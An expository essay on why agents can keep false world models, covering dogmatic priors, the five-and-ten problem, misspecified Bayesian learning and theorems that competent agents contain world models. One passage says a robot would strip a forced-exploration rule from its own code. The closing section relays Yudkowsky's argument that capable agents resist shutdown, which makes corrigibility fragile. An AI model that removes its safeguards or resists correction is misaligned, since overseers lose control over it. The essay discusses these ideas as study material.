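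1. Pick any computable policy *π*, such as "always take the usual route", and any ordinary universal prior *ξ*.
2. Define an environment *ν* that behaves exactly as *ξ* predicts for as long as the agent follows *π*. If the agent ever departs from *π*, *ν* gives it a reward of 0 from then on.
3. Form a new prior that gives *ν* a weight of 1 − *w* and *ξ* a small weight *w*. It still gives every computable environment some probability, so it too is a universal prior.
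4. While the agent follows *π*, *ν* and *ξ* make the same predictions. No observation can favour one over the other, and the weights stay at 1 − *w* and *w*.
5. Let *V* be the reward that the agent expects from continuing with *π*. If it departs from *π*, it expects 0 from *ν* and at most 1 from *ξ*, which averages to at most *w*. So whenever *V* is greater than *w*, the agent follows *π*.

For the robot that fears destruction, *V* is 0.5 because its usual route yields half the maximum reward. Its credence that the corridor is safe, which corresponds to *w*, is 0.1. Since *V* is greater than *w*, the robot stays on its usual route. If roadworks cut *V* below 0.1, the prior would no longer deter the robot, and it would try the corridor.

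Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that giving the truth a positive probability does not guarantee that an agent will correct a false model, even if it has unlimited computing power. They chose the prior to produce this failure, so the theorem does not show that a prior picked for ordinary reasons would be dogmatic. They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Even a policy that never tries anything is therefore Pareto optimal, so AIXI's Pareto optimality is no longer a reason to think that it behaves well whatever its prior.

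### The five-and-ten problem

Logic alone, without any prior about the world, can also keep an agent from checking what an action would do. In the last section, an agent proved that taking a ten-dollar bill would pay 0, so it took a five-dollar bill instead. It knew its own code and the code of its environment, which paid out the value of whichever bill it took.

Demski and Garrabrant trace the trouble to the agent's knowledge of its own behaviour. A simpler case is an agent that uses probabilities and is certain that it will not take the ten. To work out what it would get by taking the ten, it has to divide the probability of "I take the ten and get 10" by the probability of "I take the ten". Both are zero, so the result is undefined and the agent has no forecast. An agent that relies on proofs is worse off, because it gets a definite forecast that is wrong.

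A spurious counterfactual is a forecast that wrongly predicts a bad result from an action. The agent therefore avoids the action, which may remove the only feedback that could have corrected the forecast. In the proof-based version, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 proves "if I take the $10, I get $0" and so refuses the $10. As a sentence of logic, this is self-fulfilling, because an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. As a forecast of what taking the $10 would yield, it is only self-confirming, because the refusal keeps the agent from seeing that it is wrong.

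They admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the program takes the five if it finds a suitable proof and the ten if it doesn't. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the two bills pay and take the bill that the proof shows pays more. This removes the bias towards the five, but the agent's choice would then depend on the order in which it searched for proofs, which is unrelated to the money.

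### Forcing the agent to explore

An obvious solution is to make the agent sometimes try actions it would not choose. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, often does this by having the agent take a random action with some small probability *ε*. If the robot has a 1 per cent chance of taking the corridor on each trip, the chance that it takes it at least once in 500 trips is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 per cent. After one safe crossing, it earns 2 a trip.

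The same rule defeats a dogmatic prior. When the agent departs from its policy, it keeps receiving rewards and so learns that *ν* is false. The rule also blocks the proof about the ten-dollar bill, as long as the agent can't predict when it will act at random. The agent can no longer prove that it won't take the ten, so the sentence about the ten is no longer true by default.

All this assumes that the agent survives its experiments. The robot might face ten corridors and assign each a 0.9 probability of being fatal. If its estimates are generally accurate, about nine of the ten would destroy it. It can't tell which one is safe without driving in, and a rule that sends it into a corridor at random will most likely destroy it the first time. Forced exploration looks good in the north corridor example because we know that the floor there is sound.

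Reducing exploration over time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot tries the corridor with probability *ε*₁ on its first trip, *ε*₂ on its second and so on. If these probabilities add up to infinity, the robot is certain to try the corridor eventually, but under the same rule it is also certain to try any corridor that really is fatal. If they add up to a finite number and none of them is 1, there is some chance that the robot never tries the corridor and so never corrects its error. For example, if the probability starts at 1 per cent and halves with each trip, the robot has less than a 2 per cent chance of ever finding out that the floor is sound.

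The robot would also have a reason to remove the rule, because by its own estimate an enforced crossing cuts the value of its future from *N* to 0.2*N*. If it could edit its code or design a successor, it would leave the rule out. So forced exploration is not reflectively stable where the agent expects mistakes to be permanent, and the designers would have to stop the agent from removing the rule. The robot would not have this objection to a test that cannot destroy it, such as pushing a loaded trolley into the corridor or asking for a survey. The most it could then lose is a trolley, so the experiment would be worthwhile to a robot that was patient enough.

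### When no hypothesis is true

Every remedy so far requires the agent to give some credence to the true hypothesis from the start. The robot, for example, always gave some credence to the floor being sound. If an agent's model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is true, the agent will never reach the truth, however much it explores.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is part of the world it models can't have the true description of that world among its hypotheses. The agent is smaller than its environment, so its memory can't hold even one complete and accurate description of the environment. Many of the guarantees proved for Bayesian learning therefore don't apply to such an agent.

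Learning still leads somewhere. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where a Bayesian ends up after a large number of independent observations. The answer involves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If *p\** is the true distribution and *q* is a hypothesis, the divergence is

*D*(*p\** ‖ *q*) = Σ *p\**(*y*) ln[*p\**(*y*)/*q*(*y*)],

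where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *y*. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Under suitable conditions, the agent's credence gathers on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a general form of this result, which also covers models too rich for a finite list of numbers to describe.

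Suppose a forklift blocks an aisle on 60 per cent of the robot's trips, but the robot considers only two possibilities, 40 per cent and 90 per cent. The divergence is about 0.08 for 40 per cent and 0.31 for 90 per cent. If the robot starts out treating the two as equally likely and finds the aisle blocked on 60 of its first 100 trips, the odds in favour of 40 per cent are about ten billion to one. The robot is now practically certain of a false number, and further evidence will only make it more certain, so its confidence is not a sign of accuracy.

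Berk's result concerns someone who watches passively, but an agent's actions affect what it sees. The hypothesis that fits best may depend on what the agent does, and what the agent does depends on which hypothesis it believes. Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk–Nash equilibrium as a state in which the two agree. The agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and it believes only hypotheses that come closest to the truth for the data its own actions produce. If *σ*(*a*) is how often it takes action *a*, the closest hypotheses *h* are those that minimise

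Σ *σ*(*a*) *D*(*P\**(· | *a*) ‖ *P*(· | *a*, *h*)).

This sum is zero in a self-confirming equilibrium but need not be in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, so there the agent's predictions can stay wrong about things it sees every day. Esponda and Pouzo's main result is that if the behaviour of agents who learn in this way settles down, it settles into a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

In one of their examples, taken from a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an instructor sees a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then sees him perform again. The two performances are independent random scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so her comments have no effect. But she believes that the second score equals the first, plus an effect that depends on whether she praised or criticised, plus noise. She wants a high second score, but her reputation suffers if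 she criticises an above-average performance or praises a below-average one. The loss is a constant *κ* times the size of the first score.

Better performances tend to follow the poor ones she criticises, and worse performances tend to follow the good ones she praises, because each score depends partly on luck. If *κ* is 2, the equations balance when she criticises every score below about 0.88, which is 81 per cent of them. In her data, criticism then appears to raise the next score by about 0.33 and praise appears to lower it by about 1.43. The gap of 1.76 equals her loss from criticising a score of 0.88. She would do better to give honest comments, which involve no such loss.

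A little exploration would correct the robot's model but would barely change the instructor's. If she tossed a coin to decide how to treat one student in a hundred, the results would have almost no effect on her averages, which depend mostly on the other ninety-nine. If she tossed a coin for every student, both estimates would settle at zero. But she already has results for praise and for criticism, so she has no reason to think she would learn anything from an experiment.

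### The overconfident worker

A false model can also fit the agent's data perfectly. Suppose a worker's daily output, net of the strain of the work, is

ability + *f* × effort − ½ × effort²,

plus some random variation. His ability is 1 and *f*, which measures how much his effort achieves, is also 1. He knows the formula but is sure that his ability is 1.2, and he tries to learn *f* from his results.

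For a given *f*, the best effort is equal to *f*. He therefore ought to choose an effort of 1, which gives an output of 1.5. If he does so, his model leads him to expect 1.2 + *f* − 0.5, and the only value of *f* that makes this 1.5 is 0.8. He concludes that effort achieves less than he thought and cuts his own to 0.8. In general, he explains an output at effort *e* by solving

1.2 + *fe* − ½*e*² = 1 + *e* − ½*e*², which gives *f* = 1 − 0.2/*e*.

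At an effort of 0.8 this gives 0.75, at 0.75 it gives 0.733, and the sequence continues down to a value at which *f* and effort are equal. That requires *f*² − *f* + 0.2 = 0, and the solution he reaches is about 0.72. (The other solution, about 0.28, is unstable, because the smallest change in effort sends him away from it.)

| Effort | Output he expects | True average output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 (his choice) | 1.46 | 1.46 |
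| 1 | 1.42 | 1.5 |

His model is now exactly right about the effort he makes, so he is in a self-confirming equilibrium as well as a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But it is wrong about the effort he ought to make, in a way that keeps him from making it. He loses less than 3 per cent of his output as a result.

Working at full effort on half of his days would not correct his model as long as he remains sure of his ability. His results at an effort of 0.72 imply an *f* of 0.72, and his results at an effort of 1 imply 0.8. No single value fits both, so he would settle on a compromise of about 0.77. The misfit is evidence that his model is wrong, but because he is certain of his ability, he can only attribute it to chance.

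### Would comparing models rescue him?

He might do better if he kept another model in reserve. The economist Cuimin Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studied agents who do this, and the *American Economic Review* published the work in 2026 as *Robust Misspecified Models*. Her agent uses one model at a time to choose its actions, and after each result it compares that model with a rival. The comparison uses the Bayes factor,

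*λ* = (probability of the data under the rival)/(probability of the data under the current model).

Each of these probabilities is an average over the hypotheses in the model, weighted by that model's prior. The agent switches to the rival if *λ* rises above a threshold *α* > 1, and switches back if *λ* falls below 1/*α*. Statisticians commonly treat a Bayes factor of 20 as strong evidence.

A full Bayesian would give each model a probability and average their predictions. Ba doubts that people can do this with world views that contradict each other, such as Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy. Her agent is also passive. It always takes the action that is best under its current model and never runs an experiment to tell the two models apart.

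She says that a model persists against a rival if the agent has a positive probability of eventually settling on that model and never switching again. A model is globally robust if it persists against every possible rival, including the truth. Her main theorem is that, for at least some choice of prior, a false model is globally robust if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that can hold the agent. An equilibrium can hold the agent if someone who used only that model would have a positive probability of eventually taking only the equilibrium actions.

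An agent does not always stay in a self-confirming equilibrium. In an example from Ba's *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (2025), the equilibrium belief makes two actions look equally good, only one of which is part of the equilibrium. Chance runs of data repeatedly lead the agent to choose the other action and leave the equilibrium.

The theorem holds for every threshold above 1. If a model keeps making slightly wrong predictions about what the agent sees, a high threshold can delay its replacement for a long time but can't prevent it. Suppose the worker considers only values of *f* in steps of 0.1. He settles at 0.7, where his model predicts an output of 1.445 and the true value is 1.455. If his daily output has a standard deviation of 0.2, the logarithm of the Bayes factor in favor of the true model grows on average by 0.01²/(2 × 0.2²), or 0.00125, a day. The Bayes factor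 takes about 2,400 working days to reach 20.

An inexact model is also vulnerable when the agent considers only small revisions. Ba shows this by mixing a small amount of the true distribution into a model's predictions. The mixture barely differs from the original, but its KL divergence from the truth is lower, so it outperforms the original in the long run. An agent that never imagines anything radically new would still drop the model, provided it can revise its predictions in any direction. The instructor's theory would not survive such a comparison, though it might survive if she considered only rivals that share her basic assumption about how scores arise.

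### Why the prior has to be entrenched

A self-confirming equilibrium gives a model the chance to last, but the agent might abandon the model before getting there. This is where the prior comes in. Let *c* be the weight that the false model's prior gives to the hypotheses that are right in equilibrium. As long as the agent takes only equilibrium actions, those hypotheses give the data the same probability, *L*, as the truth does. The false model as a whole therefore gives the data a probability of at least *cL*. Against a rival that consists of the truth alone,

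*λ* ≤ *L*/(*cL*) = 1/*c*.

If *c* is greater than 1/*α*, *λ* can never reach the threshold. If *c* is smaller, the false model's other hypotheses lose their weight as data come in, *λ* climbs towards 1/*c* and the agent switches. Ba proves that *c* > 1/*α* is also the condition for global robustness at a given prior. Other rival models may by luck fit the data better than the truth for a while, but there is always a positive probability that their advantage never grows large enough to make the agent switch.

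With a threshold of 20, the worker keeps his false model only if his prior gives more than 5 per cent to an *f* of about 0.72. If he spreads his prior evenly over ten values that include this one, it gets 10 per cent, and the Bayes factor in favour of the truth can never exceed 10. If he spreads it over fifty values, this one gets 2 per cent, and the Bayes factor approaches 50. He then gives up the false model once the factor passes 20, even though the model predicts his results as well as the truth does.

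Rival models are also penalised for spreading their priors. Suppose the worker's rival model leaves both ability and *f* open and spreads its prior evenly over 100 combinations. Two of these, the true one and his own, fit what he sees at an effort of 0.72. The rival therefore has 2 per cent of its prior on values that fit, while his model has 10 per cent, so *λ* settles near 0.2. By this measure, his false model looks five times better than a model that contains the truth. Simplicity is usually a good reason to prefer a model, but here it helps keep him from correcting his error.

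An agent can even lose a correct model in this way. Ba describes a news reader who can choose a left-wing, a moderate or a right-wing outlet when the moderate view is correct. Her model allows for all three views, including the correct one, but she starts out nearly certain that the left-wing view is correct and reads the left-wing outlet. Her model predicts more left-leaning reports than the outlet carries, while a cruder model that allows only for the left-wing and right-wing views predicts the reports exactly. As her initial certainty approaches 1, so does the probability that she permanently switches to the cruder model. She then ends up with one of the two extreme outlets, not necessarily the one she started with.

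These results depend on how the agent compares models. If it judges each model by its best-fitting hypothesis instead of averaging over the prior, a larger model that contains the current one can never do worse. Ba shows that under this rule no model is globally robust if the threshold is low, and that when outcomes are continuous, none is robust at any threshold. Such an agent would not get permanently stuck with a false model, but it also might not keep a true one.

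An agent's general worry that its models are wrong may not lead it to correct them. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent that fears the true model is missing from its list and hedges against this. Its concern fades if its models explain past observations well. The overconfident worker's model explains his observations perfectly, so he would stop worrying. Gradual change across a population can also leave false models in place. *Which misspecifications persist* (2023) considers agents that add nearby, better-fitting hypotheses to their models. Some Berk–Nash equilibria persist despite all such small changes, namely those in which the agent's action is the only best response to every best-fitting hypothesis.

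Comparing models narrows the range of errors that can last. An agent with no rival model to consider can keep one that is wrong about things it sees every day. If the true model is among the rivals and the agent compares them by Ba's rule, a false model can last only if it is exactly right about the results of the actions the agent takes and wrong only about those it doesn't take. The worker is then in much the same position as the robot and needs a reason to act differently.

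### Why pessimism outlasts optimism

An agent will try an action that it falsely believes is good, but it won't try one that it falsely believes is bad. If the robot believed that another corridor had a reward of 3 when the reward was really 0, it would drive there at once and find out. Ba shows that the same asymmetry can arise when agents misjudge themselves.

Her example is an artist who chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. His revenue is (effort + talent) × demand, plus noise, and his cost is effort × (effort + 0.5). His talent is 1 and demand is 2, so the best effort is 1. He is certain of a wrong value for his talent and tries to learn demand from his revenue.

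Suppose a seller's revenue is (effort + talent) × demand, where his talent is 1 and demand is 2. If he thinks his talent is 2, his sales are lower than he expects, and he blames low demand. He then makes less effort, which leads him to lower his estimate of demand further to explain the shortfall. He ends with no effort and an estimate of 1, where his model predicts a revenue of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2. This matches his actual revenue of (0 + 1) × 2 = 2, so he sees nothing that contradicts his model. With a suitable prior, the model can persist even when he compares it with the true one.

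If he thinks his talent is 0, he attributes his surprisingly high sales to high demand. An effort of 1 brings in 4, so he infers a demand of 4, for which an effort of 2 is best. That effort brings in 6, so he lowers his estimate of demand to 3, for which an effort of 1 is best. He keeps alternating between the two efforts, and no single estimate of demand fits both results. If he is also considering a correct rival model, he will eventually switch to it, however high his threshold for switching.

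Overconfidence about talent lasts because it makes the artist pessimistic about the market, and underconfidence fails because it makes him optimistic. This asymmetry doesn't hold in every case, though. If the worker in the earlier example thought his ability was 0.8 and could choose any level of effort, he would settle at about 1.17, where his model also fits exactly. He would go back and forth like the artist only if he had to choose between separate levels of effort and his estimate of his ability fell within certain ranges. With levels half a unit apart, for example, he would go back and forth if he thought his ability was 0.7 but not if he thought it was 0.8. Ba shows that, in her general version of the problem, the total length of these ranges never shrinks to zero, whatever separate levels the agent can choose from.

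The worker, too, can explain only so much by being pessimistic about *f*. If he thought his ability was above 1.25, no value of *f* would be consistent with both his effort and his results. He would keep cutting his effort until he made none. His output would then equal his actual ability, 1, and no belief about *f* could explain why it was not above 1.25. The artist can blame the market even when he does nothing, because his sales depend on his talent multiplied by demand.

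## How wrong a competent agent's model can be

The robot, the worker and the artist can each stay wrong because each does one job that never tests the mistaken part of its model. An agent that pursues many goals relies on more of its world model, so more of its errors lead to failure. Since 2024, researchers have proved limits on how wrong a sufficiently competent agent's model can be.

Researchers have long disputed whether a capable agent needs a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model. Others cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which people often take to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The theorem proves something much weaker, and a controller that takes the same action in every situation can satisfy it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens,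 Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result, that if an agent is good enough at varied goals with many steps, its choices alone determine an accurate model of its environment.

### The bound

The agent receives a goal, sees the state of its environment and chooses an action. A simple goal is to reach a given state or take a given action now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal may require the agent to achieve several simple goals in order, or allow it to complete any one of several such sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For example, "Go to the charging point, then to bay 4, then switch on the conveyor" has a depth of 3.

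The agent has a failure rate of *δ* (no longer the discount factor of the last section) if, for every goal up to depth *n*,

probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − *δ*) × the highest probability that any policy could achieve.

If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and *δ* is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition covers only results, so it applies regardless of how the agent works internally.

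Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Theorem 1 of the paper gives a way to compute an estimate *p̂* from the agent's choices, with

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

| True probability | Failure rate | Goal depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.0105 |
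| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5,001 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |

If the goals are a hundred times as deep, the largest possible error in the agent's model is a tenth as large. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 5,001 steps must still have a fairly accurate model.

### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or choices. Suppose a scanner in the warehouse reads a label with probability *p*. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

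- turn left, then scan 25 labels and have at most *k* scans succeed; or
- turn right, then scan 25 labels and have more than *k* succeed.

The robot can't influence the scanner, and its first turn commits it to one option, so it should choose the more likely one. It should turn right when *k* is small and left when *k* is large. The value of *k* at which it switches, divided by 25, is an estimate of *p*. The experimenter can repeat this for every state, action and outcome. Each scan counts as two steps, one to reach the scanner and one for the result, so 25 scans plus the first turn give the goal a depth of 51.

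If *p* is 0.5 but the robot's estimate is 0.7, it will turn right when *k* is 15, because that estimate predicts 17 or 18 successes. The true probability of more than 15 successes is 11 per cent, so turning left would have had an 89 per cent chance of success. That one choice implies a failure rate of at least 0.87.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can turn either way only when *k* is 12, where the two options are equally likely to succeed. It must turn right when *k* is 11, because that option succeeds 66 per cent of the time and the other 34 per cent, and left when *k* is 13, because the odds are reversed. The estimate is therefore 12/25 or 13/25, within 0.02 of the truth. The general bound of 0.105 is looser because it has to hold for every probability and every failure rate. For low failure rates and deep goals, Richens and colleagues derive an error that shrinks roughly as *δ*/√*n*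 plus 1/*n*.

### Rare events

The bound is weak in the last row of the table, where the largest possible error is twice the probability itself. The agent's model might therefore give the event a probability of zero or three times the true value. The agent would have to be competent at goals about 22,000 steps deep to bring the bound down to a tenth of the probability.

Suppose the scanner jams on 1 per cent of scans. One robot thinks that jams never happen, and another thinks that they happen on 2 per cent of scans. The true chance of no jams in 25 scans is 78 per cent, and both robots correctly bet on no jams. They also bet correctly for every larger number of jams, so the 25-scan test can't distinguish either of them from a robot with the true belief.

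Other goals might expose these errors. If the warehouse had a fair coin, an experimenter could ask the robot to get either a jam in a single scan or a run of heads, and let it choose which to try. The chance of seven heads in a row is 0.8 per cent, so the robot that thinks jams impossible would wrongly choose the coin. The chance of six is 1.6 per cent, so the other robot would wrongly choose the jam. Both mistakes exceed a failure rate of 0.1. Competence at every goal of a given depth can therefore require a more accurate model than the bound does, if the environment contains suitable events for comparison.

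Small errors of this kind can change decisions when the stakes are high. Suppose a robot accepts the risk of a costly but repairable accident only if the accident's probability is below one in 10,000, and the true probability is one in 20,000. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the bound allows an error of 0.0015, which is fifteen times the robot's threshold. The robot could therefore overestimate the probability and refuse a risk it would accept if its model were accurate.

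### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs to know which action is best, but not how good that action is. If one lever opens a gate 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, the agent should pull the first, and it should do the same if the figures are 6 and 5 per cent.

Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that even if an agent chooses optimally for every goal that requires a certain result at the very next step, its choices place no limit on any single transition probability. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so any pattern of choices is consistent with any value of that probability from 0 to 1.

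The agent's choices can still show that one action is at least as good as another for some purpose. But an agent can perform perfectly on one-step tasks with a badly miscalibrated model, so good performance on them is poor evidence that the model is accurate enough for a long plan.

### Tests on imperfect agents

Few real agents meet the condition in Theorem 1, because complete failure on a single goal makes *δ* equal to 1. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of their method on agents that broke the condition. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action in each state had at most 5 possible outcomes. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

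At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, but the recovered models were quite accurate on average. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, the average error fell only from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600.

Longer goals helped only up to the limit of what the agents knew. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models rather than the extraction. But each agent planned with an explicit model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a neural network trained without one.

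### When conditions change

In Theorem 1 the goals vary but the environment always works the same way. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, earlier studied an agent with one objective in an environment that other people alter. The agent knows what they have changed and must choose well without practising under the new conditions. If it can do this for a broad enough class of changes, a model of the causes and effects behind the outcome it cares about can be recovered from its choices. If the agent always chooses perfectly, this model is exact in almost all environments. If it loses a little expected utility, the model's errors grow in proportion to the loss, and the model may omit weak causal links.

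*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To judge the patients' risks correctly from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The forum post *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains more generally that the agent has to account for whatever directly affects its objective, then for whatever affects those things, and so on.

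The agent's model can be wrong about anything outside that chain and about some things within it. An agent that maximises an outcome's average never needs to know about a variable that changes only how widely the outcome varies. Richens and Everitt also restrict their proof to tasks such as diagnosis, where the decision doesn't alter the conditions that determine its value. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do alter those conditions.

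Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs more knowledge to adapt to new conditions than to reach new goals. Suppose a warning light is on whenever a conveyor is jammed and off otherwise, and nothing a robot does affects only one of them. The robot can believe that the light causes the jams and still predict both perfectly and achieve any goal that involves them. Its error would matter only if an engineer unplugged the light, because the robot would then expect the jams to stop.

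### Where errors can survive

The proof of Theorem 1 estimates each transition probability from only about *n* goals, all of which require the agent to take that transition's action in its starting state. Competence at those goals limits the error about that transition. If the agent is bad at them, the theorem doesn't limit that error, even if the agent is excellent at everything else.

The warehouse robot is an example. The word "eventually" in these goals sets no deadline, so the extra half minute doesn't count as failure. If every bay has another route to it, a robot that avoids the north corridor will still reach each one with probability 1, and its failure rate on deliveries is zero at any depth. Its success on deliveries therefore doesn't constrain what it believes about the corridor. The error shows only in a goal such as "drive through the north corridor". The best policy would always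 succeed at that, but the robot refuses to try, so its failure rate is 1.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that all real agents are uneven in this way. They prove that if an agent chooses without randomness, by the current state and the goal alone, and is not optimal, then no failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth. Small losses can accumulate over a long task. An agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible at each of 100 independent steps achieves 37 per cent of the best possible success rate, and over 1,000 steps, 0.004 per cent.

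They therefore certify a model one transition at a time, using only goals whose best success rate depends on that transition. For failure rates below one half, their bound is

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1/[2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)] + *δp*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*δ*).

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this gives 0.043 at depth 51, less than half the earlier figure of 0.105. At depth 5,001 it gives 0.031, which is worse than the earlier 0.0105, because the second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper. The procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so a tester can use it to confirm that an agent is right about something the tester already knows, but not to find out whether the agent is right about something nobody has measured.

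Lu and colleagues write that agents often succeed despite "a completely wrong model of irrelevant dynamics". In an online purchase, for example, success may depend on logging in, choosing the right version of a product and submitting the order. An agent that models those steps accurately can be wrong about the rest of the website and still complete the purchase.

An average measure of competence leaves even more room for such errors. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of Theorem 1 in which the agent needs a low failure rate only on average over the test goals, and the theorem then limits the average error. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With an average error of 0.01, an agent could be completely wrong about ten of the 100 state-action pairs and exactly right about the others. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this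 kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

### Permanent losses and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent sees the whole state, and that every state can be reached from every other. Nayebi makes a similar assumption about reachability and notes that it excludes environments with permanently isolated regions.

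The real warehouse can meet this condition because the north corridor's floor is sound, but the warehouse the robot imagines can't, because the robot can be permanently destroyed in it. If some other corridor really were fatal, the theorem would not apply to that warehouse. Testing the risk of collapse requires many crossings, and the first collapse would prevent the rest. The dogmatic prior in the last section relies on the same kind of permanent loss.

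If the robot had to bet on either surviving a single crossing or falling through, its choice would show whether it thought a collapse more likely than not, but not whether its credence was 0.51 or 0.99. An experimenter might find that out by having the robot compare the collapse with runs of heads in coin tosses. But we would have no reason to expect the robot's belief to be accurate, because it can't become competent at such goals by practice.

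The other assumptions matter less than they seem to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version for agents that act partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. The rate must be below one half because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options achieves at least half the best success rate, even if it knows nothing. The paper also gives much simpler test goals for agents that don't act at random, in which the agent chooses between *r* successes in a row, with probability *p*^*r*, and *s* failures in a row, with probability (1 − *p*)^*s*. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly as log *n*/*n*.

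More surprisingly, Cifuentes showed that the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent following the best policy can wander at random until it happens to take the right action in the right place. Only its first choice is informed, but it needs to know *p* to make that choice well. This works because the experimenter judges success by the real state, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities. The result might also be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long, since wandering at random is slow.

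Nayebi reaches a compatible conclusion. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so an agent can predict observations well without identifying the real process. To do so, it must remember enough to tell apart histories that lead to clearly different predictions. An agent can therefore be wrong about hidden causes as long as nothing it sees or aims for depends on them.

### The extracted model and the agent's own

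The Richens theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment, so "contain" describes the result better than "need", the verb in the title of the published conference version, *General agents need world models*. The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with a model, or that any part of it represents one. For example, a robot could have a long list with the right first move for every goal, and an experimenter could calculate *p* from the list even though no entry records it.

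Richens and colleagues aim to recover how the environment actually works. They also describe a variant that recovers what the agent believes about it. This variant assumes that the agent's choices are good according to the agent's own model, rather than in the real environment. The same method then returns that model, with the same bound on the error.

Together, the two versions limit how far a competent agent's beliefs can be from the truth. Suppose the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 up to depth 51, both in reality and according to its own model. For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, the estimate from its choices is within 0.105 of the truth and within 0.105 of what the agent believes, so the belief can be wrong by at most 0.21. This bound holds only if the agent's own model also meets the assumptions, which the warehouse robot's model does not.

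An agent can have perfect transition probabilities and still be wrong about why its actions have the effects they do. A robot might overestimate both the weight of every parcel and the strength of its own motor by a factor of two. The two errors cancel out, so it predicts every movement correctly. If none of its goals involves weighing a parcel, no test of its choices will reveal the mistake, although asking it what a parcel weighs might.

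An agent may also know more than its choices show. An agent that has an accurate model but plans badly may fail at so many goals that the method recovers very little, though examining its internal activations might reveal the model. The method also requires an agent that accepts stated goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out that both theorems work by changing the label that specifies the agent's task or conditions. An agent that receives no such label has to infer its situation from experience, so whatever it knows about the world must be in its memory. A language model's statements may also differ from its choices. It could describe the north corridor as dangerous in conversation and then route a robot through it, and a model extracted from its routes would show a sound floor.

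## Giving an agent a false belief on purpose

*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, compares making an AI system corrigible to making a system that has learned arithmetic get one sum wrong. A corrigible system lets its makers correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky imagines a system that has done so many sums that its workings reflect the general structure of arithmetic. Its makers then want it to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. He thinks training might achieve this for familiar problems, but that the exception would very probably break on new mathematics far from the training examples.

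Corrigibility, like the wrong sum, conflicts with correct reasoning. An agent with almost any goal can work out that it will achieve less if someone switches it off. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls corrigibility "anti-natural" for this reason. Developers could make the agent suspend its usual problem-solving whenever programmers step in, but according to the supplement, such exceptions are much more fragile than one unified set of dispositions.

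The two cases differ because reality, as Yudkowsky writes elsewhere in his list, "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at goals in the same way. Anyone trying to plant a false belief therefore faces the arithmetic problem literally.

In an online discussion of the comparison, one reader worked out what would happen to the planted sum:

1. A system that learns from evidence will come across evidence against the sum.
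2. A system that looks for general principles will notice that the sum conflicts with other things it knows.
3. Any mechanism that protects the sum from revision must also protect itself.
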